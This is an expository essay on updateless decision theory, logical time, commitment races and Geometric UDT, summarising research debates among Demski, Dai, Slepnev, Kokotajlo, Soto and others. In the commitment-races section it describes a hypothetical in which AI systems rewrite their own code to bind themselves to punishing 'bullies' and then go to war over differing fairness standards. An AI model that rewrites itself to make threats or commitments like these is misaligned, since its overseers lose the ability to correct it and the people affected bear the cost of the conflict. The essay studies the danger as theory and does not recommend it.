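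In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once and reason in the usual way get $1 each. In a repeated version, there is a 90% chance of another round after each one. Playing tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects $30 in total, while one who always defects expects $14, with $5 from the first round and $9 from the rest.

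In logical time, the earlier rounds are the game as the players would play it after less thought. An agent using tit-for-tat works out what its opponent would have done with a little less thinking and copies that. Two such agents cooperate at every level of thought, including the one at which they actually play, and get $3 each. An opponent that defects at every level against such an agent gets $1.

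One weakness of the analogy is that only one of these rounds pays out. An agent could cooperate in every version with less thought, defect in the real one, and collect $5. The best defence relies on the first premise. Smaller games also have real rounds, so an agent that defects whenever the money is real will have defected there too, and its opponent can find that out. This protects the opponent only as far as the smaller games resemble the larger one.

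The agents must also take the repetition into account when they choose. Demski observes that agents using logical induction learn from all the nearby copies of a game but consider only the utility of their one decision, and that this makes them do worse even on that decision. They converge, more or less, to a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, like a traffic light, assigns each player an action and nobody gains by deviating. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* develops this result by treating a game as a contest between one player and everyone else. Unfortunately, the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect, because a player assigned to cooperate always gains by defecting.

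### The folk theorem

Agents that do treat the game as repeated have a different problem. The folk theorem is, roughly, that if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves. In the dilemma above, a player can guarantee $1 a round by always defecting, so mutual cooperation, at $3 a round, is an equilibrium. So is cooperating once every ten rounds, for an average of $1.20, with any departure from the schedule punished by permanent defection. Under the same threat, one player could cooperate every round while the other defected every second round. They would average $1.50 and $4, and the exploited player would accept this because the alternative is $1.

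To explain why agents find the bad equilibria hard to avoid, Demski draws on a paper by Yoav Shoham and colleagues, *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* A player using tit-for-tat learns how the other player behaves and teaches the other player that defecting will leave it worse off. Doing both is usually wise, but Demski found it hard to say what pursuing both aims at once would mean. Researchers on multi-agent learning typically avoid the difficulty by having agents play repeatedly to learn equilibria of the single-round game. He found this strange, since repeating a game gives the players reasons to behave differently than they would in a single round.

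He also could not see how an agent could learn the right strategy for a repeated game by playing that whole game many times, since that is just a longer repeated game. The other player would have to forget each session before the next one began, but if the agent forgot as well, it would learn nothing.

A commenter, migueltorrescosta, asked why agents couldn't learn to play the single game through repetition without memory. They would update their estimates of each other's moves, but their strategies could not refer to earlier games, which would rule out tit-for-tat. Demski replied that an agent that learns at all already lets earlier games affect what it does. In Chicken, for example, a learning method could check whether going straight teaches the other player to swerve, which would bring back the excluded strategy as part of the learning method. He also did not see what real situation the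 proposal would model. dranorter still saw something right in the proposal, because an agent can deliberately stay early in logical time, for instance by calculating an opponent's behaviour but refusing to look at certain aspects of it.

### Ordering by proof

Demski imagines a program that proves every theorem in order of proof length. A fact's logical time is the moment when the program proves it. This ordering becomes strange when two agents use different axioms. Stronger axioms allow shorter proofs, so a predictor with stronger axioms may be able to prove what an agent will do before the agent, by its own reckoning, has decided. The agent concludes from its weaker axioms that the predictor comes earlier and is beyond its influence. Yet agents that act as if they controlled the prediction do better, as in Slepnev's version of Agent Simulates Predictor.

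The trouble arises because logical time has two dimensions here, proof length and axiom strength. The agent is later in length because it can search through longer proofs, while the predictor is later in strength because it has stronger axioms. Logical induction merges the two, since running longer makes up for weaker axioms, which leaves computing time as more or less the only measure.

Agents can still predict each other after this change. A young inductor can accurately forecast a much older agent from what similar agents do, provided the older agent settles into a reliable pattern. But the forecast may be wrong, because the inductor has not run the computation it is forecasting. The older agent therefore always adds a little information, which Demski considers enough to break the loop. The version with proofs carries a similar risk, which is easier to forget, that adding axioms will make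 the system inconsistent.

### A race to know less

In June 2019 Demski used these ideas to argue that UDT was wrong in spirit, not just in detail. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* begins with the advantage UDT has over updateful opponents. In Chicken, a UDT agent can decide to go straight, or never to give way to a bully, and an opponent that responds to what it observes has to adapt. UDT agents want to move first in every game, or at least have the option. They also want to know in advance how others would react to each policy they might adopt.

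Two such agents cannot both have this. Each tries to understand how the other would respond to it without letting the other's actual decision influence its own. Demski compares this to two people who have to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. He calls it "a race to make the most uninformed decision." The race also makes the decision harder, because an agent has far more policies than actions to choose from, yet has to choose sooner and in a way simple enough for others to predict.

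A single agent can coordinate with itself in this way because its decisions all start from the same prior. Demski compares the prior to the veil of ignorance in moral philosophy, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position in society they will occupy. He sees no good reason to assume that separate agents stand behind the same veil. In practice, people's beliefs are similar because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. But behind the veil they lack what they have learned, so they no longer know how to construct the same veil.

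In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn it by repeating the game, in fact or in imagination. An updateless agent that has not yet looked at how such games go cannot draw on this experience. Repetition also changes the problem. If both players in the repeated dilemma above commit at the start to tit-for-tat, they expect $30 each, and if both commit to constant defection, they expect $10 each. If they choose differently, the one using tit-for-tat expects $9 and the defector $14. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated dilemma a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable but only for players who expect it. At these stakes, tit-for-tat is the better choice if the other player has more than a one in seventeen chance of choosing it too, but the agent needs some grounds for believing in even this small chance.

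Demski saw a form of learning even in agents that appear only to prove theorems. FairBot is a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots can prove this about each other, so they cooperate. This looks like the kind of cooperation that UDT agents ought to achieve. One can calculate what such programs do round by round, counting a statement as provable in a given round if it held in every earlier one. The first round has no earlier rounds, so the other player's cooperation counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the other player defects, then defects in every later round, which is a well-known strategy for repeated games called Grim Trigger. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates only in the first round, and the calculation settles on mutual defection. Demski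 said that this was far from a proof of anything, but he took it as a sign that reasoning about other players requires a form of learning.

He still thought that an agent should be updateless about empirical facts, such as how a coin landed. He no longer thought this made sense for logical facts, because agents need to learn those to find an equilibrium together. He was uncomfortable treating the two kinds so differently, since he doubted there was a clean division between them. He raised the possibility that agents might learn to behave updatelessly in the cases UDT gets right, without starting from a fixed prior that they never revise.

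Dai agreed with Demski's account of UDT's aims. He argued that any decision theory we come up with may have flaws that others can exploit, so it is safer to use superhuman amounts of computation on philosophy, including the search for better decision theories, before relying on any one of them. A commenter objected that thinking more cannot make an agent exploitable, and gave the example of Chicken, where a UDT agent will swerve for a madman. If a clever opponent turns itself into a madman to exploit this, the UDT agent can go straight. The opponent would have foreseen that, so it would never have made the change.

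Another participant asked the commenter to imagine playing Chicken, as a human, against a UDT agent with vastly more computing power. The human can refuse to swerve, knowing that the agent will simulate this decision and conclude that it should swerve. To avoid swerving, the agent would have to learn the human's decision without treating it as settled. This is updatelessness about logic, the part of the theory that nobody knew how to construct.

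Slepnev doubted that a general solution existed. He thought that both the best player of a multiplayer game and the choice of a theory of the best player depend on who the other players are. In his view, UDT solves part of the problem, and it makes sense to solve more of it by working on precise toy problems. Demski agreed that no strategy does well against every opponent, but he did not think this ruled out a general solution. No strategy does well in every environment either, yet decision theory can identify the best one given the agent's uncertainty about its environment. He wanted game theory to work in the same way, with no special rules for reasoning about other agents. Someone answered that game theory already has no such rules, because it doesn't depend on how players reason and applies equally to the side-blotched lizard, whose three mating types do not reason at all.

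### Commitment races

Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) set out the danger more generally, crediting Demski, Dai and Garrabrant with describing the updateless case. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether someone created their present options by threatening them. These agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to threats already in place. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. Becoming updateless is like making many such commitments at once.

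In the game of Chicken above, suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to going straight. Each also expects an uncommitted opponent to notice a commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth

0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50

If two drivers who both wait would both swerve, waiting is worth −$0.50, so both commit and each loses $100. Neither has miscalculated, but each would have waited if it had thought the other was more than 10% likely to commit.

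Kokotajlo's own example shows that even defensive commitments can lead to disaster. Two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. The first treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they have ten units of some resource to divide, the second system can use at most five, and both get nothing if they fight. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system about 6.7 units and the second about 3.3, while the Nash solution gives them five each. If the first system insists on 6.7 and the second on five, they go to war because they disagree about what is fair.

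Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they know enough to see this coming, because each does better by committing before the others, though all would benefit from thinking longer first. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that no real commitment had been possible. Human threats are also less dangerous because people can rarely bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem would be a big one.

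Yudkowsky, who had invented a forerunner of UDT called timeless decision theory, thought that only agents that respond foolishly to commitments would get into such races. Suppose he and another agent have $10 to divide. He considers $5 each fair, but the other agent demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent would then expect slightly less than $5, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it committed. One reply was that the other agent could use the same method to punish him for his idea of fairness. Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve.

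In February 2024 Soto, drawing partly on his work with Demski, argued that the difficulty is a fundamental trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but it also gives others a way to influence what it does. In Chicken, an agent that goes straight only if it finds that the other will swerve gives the other a reason to go straight. This can happen even if the agent never watches the other driver, because it can learn what the other is likely to do just by thinking about it. The agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, others can influence the decision too, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless.

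Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed with this description but said his argument didn't depend on the agent fearing information. The agent must still decide from its prior which information its actions will depend on, and no rule settles this for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash. For example, the two drivers who each put the risk at 5% will still crash, whatever they learn after committing.

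Soto also doubted that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a system improves, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more capable agents can find better ways to cooperate and better ways to take advantage of each other. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would both settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

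## Whether an updateless agent can learn

In 2019 Demski still thought that an agent should be updateless about how a coin landed. His August 2024 post, *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, casts doubt on that too. It starts with an agent that has just paid Omega $100 in a counterfactual mugging. A week later Omega makes the same offer and explains that it is using the same coin flip. Omega will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

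Judged from the prior, paying is worth $4,950 each week, however many weeks have passed. After a hundred weeks the agent has lost $10,000, and under UDT it should still pay. Demski suspects that many readers who would gladly pay at first would feel foolish by then, especially if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin. But Dai thought that UDT handled the case correctly, and another commenter saw no difference from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example only persuades people who already share the intuition, and said he had a better example.

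### Lizard World

People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assume that the agent's prior matches the problem description. A real agent would have to learn that it faces Omega and that Omega is honest. To learn such things, it needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many possible worlds, including very odd ones.

In Lizard World, the inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any visitor whose policy is updateful everywhere else. Demski supposes that an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up there and a 50% chance of ending up on Earth. A much smaller chance of Lizard World is enough if the reward is large. If the chance is 1%, a policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, so the agent should refuse to pay if the lizards offer more than about $490,000. After decades on Earth, the agent knows it isn't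 in Lizard World, but it still chooses by its prior, so it never pays.

One commenter pointed out that a broad prior would also contain worlds that punish updateful behaviour, and that the two might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel.

Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble. An updateful agent might start out fairly sure that a God who never intervenes in this life will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would presumably give such Gods a low probability, and Dai saw no reason it could not do the same for the lizards. Demski replied that an updateful agent has more ways to recover from a bad prior. Evidence can lower the probability of a bad hypothesis, and people can correct the agent's estimates of the value of its actions. Neither helps a UDT agent,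 because neither changes the prior. Demski also doubted that a preference for simple hypotheses would exclude worlds like the lizards'.

This reply works better against most religious hypotheses than against Dai's, in which God never intervenes and so leaves no evidence. With Dai's hypothesis, even the updateful agent has to rely on a sensible prior. But the UDT agent has to rely on one for everything, including worlds it has already learned are not real.

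### Letting go of the prior slowly

Demski formulates a condition called Eventual Learning. An agent satisfies it if, at each time t, the agent follows UDT using as its prior the beliefs it would have after updating on everything it had observed by time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The function f works much as it did in policy selection, except that here it delays the use of observations.

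Suppose f(t) = t/2, with t in weeks, and an agent that already knows Omega's terms sees the coin land tails in week 10. Through week 19 it chooses by beliefs that predate the toss, so it pays ten times. In week 20 it takes the toss into account and stops, having lost $1,000. It would eventually stop worrying about lizards in the same way. But if Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because the beliefs it used would never include the latest toss.

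Demski says he is "not necessarily endorsing" the condition as a requirement of rationality. He uses it to show that a UDT agent can easily fail to learn, and that this seems bad. The condition is very weak, since f(t) = t satisfies it and makes the agent completely updateful. Demski has a slower f in mind but doesn't say how slow.

An agent that drops its old prior on a schedule has a reason, by that prior, to rewrite itself so that it keeps the prior. The tiling theorems are meant to rule out this kind of instability. The alternative is to keep UDT and allow only priors under which other possible worlds have limited influence on the agent's choices. But Demski's imaginary interlocutor objects that one must then explain why reality should conform to the limit, or else admit to recommending delusion. Demski grants that nothing in reality rules out a Lizard World. He compares the restriction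 to a common assumption in theories of learning, that an environment contains no deadly traps, which is false but needed to show that exploring is rational.

A later reviewer of the post (also titled *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*) agreed that no agent can stick perfectly to its prior and also learn. The reviewer favored sticking to the prior about physics and learning about logic, much as Demski had been inclined to do in 2019. Lizard World seems to be a problem for that division, because whether one lives among lizards is not a question of logic. The reviewer believed that a formal version of the position would imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

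### Which prior to trust

The interlocutor says that a UDT agent departs from what would be best in its actual circumstances only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is good only if the prior is good.

He then imagines that we know exactly what humans value and can build an AI that follows UDT, so that all we need is a prior. The interlocutor suggests using the human one. A broader prior would have the AI give up things people care about for the sake of worlds that nobody believes in. Unfortunately no one knows precisely what the human prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could work out which of them is right. If it stays updateless between the two, it may settle on a plan that is catastrophic according to the right one, so it had better update on what it finds out. Demski says the same goes for us, since we too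 are still working out which prior to use. (In *Coherent Care* he later made a related suggestion about an agent that is uncertain what it values.)

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin introduced the term open-minded updatelessness in a July 2023 post of that name. Their agents are unaware of some possibilities, like a board game player who has never heard of one of the rules. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of that possibility, and follows the best plan still open to it under that prior. This differs from updating on evidence because the old prior gave the new possibility no probability.

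They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her. Alice plans to go straight whatever happens, so she expects the other driver to swerve. He goes straight, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy and go straight no matter what she plans. A crash is worth −10 to her and swerving is worth −1. If she decides that she should have given craziness a probability of p from the start, then going straight is worth −10p, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10. But a sane driver who foresees this will go straight to make her think he might be crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation and also follow the plan that is best by its revised prior. They prefer the best plan, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

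Growing awareness does not by itself remove the lizards, because they were in the prior from the beginning. Demski needs the agent to be able to lower the probability of a world it had already considered. One of the three authors commented on his post that their original idea also allowed revising a prior by reflecting on how to set priors, which is closer to what Demski needs.

### Bargaining between branches

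Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor suggested to Demski that the agent could treat the possibilities as parties to a negotiation. The terms they would agree on determine how much weight each possibility gets, and the two outcomes of a fair coin need not get equal weight.

In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times, always using the same coin flip. He assumes each branch would end up with $0 if the two failed to agree, so the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their final amounts.

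| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice. A third payment would raise its wealth by about 49% on heads but cut it by a third on tails, so the product of the two wealth levels would fall slightly. This fits the intuition that one should pay for a while and then stop.

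The result depends on the assumption that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. If failing to agree instead meant refusing Omega, each branch would keep its $500, and any payment would leave the tails branch worse off. Demski recognizes that the branch that gains from a mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays, so he vaguely imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

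Soto thought that Demski was trying to get both sides of a trade-off that Soto had described in a post that February. He held that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Even updating on which beliefs one endorses may be unsafe, because somebody could punish an agent for doing so.

Demski was comfortable assuming that nobody does, as long as the resulting theory still behaved somewhat sanely if somebody did. He added that an agent that pays Omega a limited number of times gets some of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto answered that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep others, but can't do both with any particular cake. Demski saw no conflict, since he was talking about repeated situations. That seems right for the weekly mugging, but it doesn't tell the agent which cakes to eat. Soto thought Demski's theory was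 too general to answer that, and wanted to look at the details of human priors and the actual environment instead.

### Puppies and rainbows

Slepnev did not see why the AI with two candidate priors needed to update. He imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation that could be run to find out which is which. A UDT agent with enough time runs the computation and opens the right envelope, because its best policy is to act on the result. If it lacks the time, it opens neither.

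Demski's answer became the main example in *Geometric UDT*, which he published in November 2025. In the example, people have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies or rainbows, before building a superintelligence, and they give the two even odds. The AI will be able to tell which is right within seconds of starting up. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with whichever one humans don't value is worth nothing.

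If only the actual world counts, a policy of finding out what humans value and then making it is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows is worth 50, so the UDT agent learns, as Slepnev said.

But humans may also care what happens in other possible worlds. Someone who cares what happens in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, cares about all its possible patterns, not just those that have been run on a computer. Mathematics presumably contains descriptions or good approximations of both puppy-world and rainbow-world. If humans value puppies in this way, they will want the AI to make puppies even in the possible world where humans value rainbows. Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

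Suppose both hypotheses are like this and count the other world as much as their own. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows are right and nothing if puppies are. That averages 100, while learning is still worth 95.

| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |
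| Make what humans do value | 95 | 95 |

So the UDT agent makes rainbows whatever it learns about humans. Demski is unwilling to rule out nosy hypotheses by giving them zero probability, because human values may well be nosy.

### The product of gains

His proposal is another bargain, this time between hypotheses about values. The fallback is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. Write π₀ for that policy and u for utility. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses h, of

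E(u | h, π) − E(u | h, π₀)

Each factor is the agent's gain over the fallback if h is true. Demski also considers weighting the factors by the probabilities of the hypotheses.

Demski does not calculate what this rule gives in the second case, but the calculation is short. Let x be the amount of rainbows across the two worlds, from 0 for none to 2 for rainbows in both. The agent gets 100x if rainbows are right and 90(2 − x) if puppies are. The updateful fallback makes rainbows in one world and puppies in the other, so x = 1 and the values are 100 and 90. Any change to x lowers the value under one of the hypotheses, so the rule allows no trade. For example, it excludes always making rainbows, which gains 100 if rainbows are right but loses 90 if puppies are. The agent therefore keeps to the fallback and makes what humans value.

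Trade becomes possible if each world is better at making what is valued in the other. Suppose puppy-world could make rainbows worth 200 instead of 100, and rainbow-world could make puppies worth 180 instead of 90. If they trade, the gains are 100 and 90, and the product is 9,000. An updateful agent would not make this trade.

A commenter pointed out that the rule needs one correction, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the first case, where only the actual world counts, making what humans don't value loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. That policy therefore also scores 9,000, and the formula as written would select the worst policy available. The correction is to consider only policies that do no worse than the fallback under any hypothesis.

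With that restriction, the chosen policy still maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, to distinguish it from the agent's honest prior. In the second case, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 and rainbows 9/19, so all four policies have the same expected utility.

Slepnev thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that we actually prefer an even split between puppies and rainbows. But if the split expresses our uncertainty about our true values, he thought we should want whatever is better by those values, and that Geometric UDT is better by them whichever they turn out to be. Slepnev replied that if we are also sure that our values are nosy, we face the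 same problem again.

Demski's guarantee holds only in comparison with the updateful fallback. If rainbows are right, always making them yields 200 and Geometric UDT yields 100. If puppies are right, always making rainbows yields 0 and Geometric UDT yields 90. Someone who accepts the even odds and maximises expected utility will side with Slepnev. Demski wants protection against what he calls an avoidable catastrophe. He compared this to a statistician who assumes there is a true frequency in the population and wants a method that is reliable whatever it is. In an earlier draft of his reply, which he included for context, he seemed to accept part of Slepnev's point. He wrote that the idea that we benefit from having the AI learn our values assumes that those values are not nosy.

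The proposal also has a flaw, which Demski admits. Suppose we add two hypotheses that are exact opposites, one on which noise is good and one on which it is equally bad. No policy can improve on the fallback under both. The trade between the puppy and rainbow worlds leaves the amount of noise unchanged, so its product is now 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0. This is the same as for the fallback, so the rule no longer favours the trade. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine-learning techniques, the rule can't find any improvements. He suggests that the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but he has not worked out how to choose it.

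### Trust between updateful reasoners

On his 2026 mentor page at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, Demski describes his attempts to combine UDT with learning as part of a search for decision procedures that are trustworthy in the broadest possible set of problems. He writes that he has since "de-prioritized" perfecting decision theory to model something a little closer to what happens in leading AI companies. The new model is updateful, with one logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress and another representing AI progress. He wants to know when the first should trust the second.

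In *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026), Demski describes working on this with Anson Berns and with Anthropic's model Claude, which writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. He notes that the setup is naive as decision theory, since it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updatelessness.
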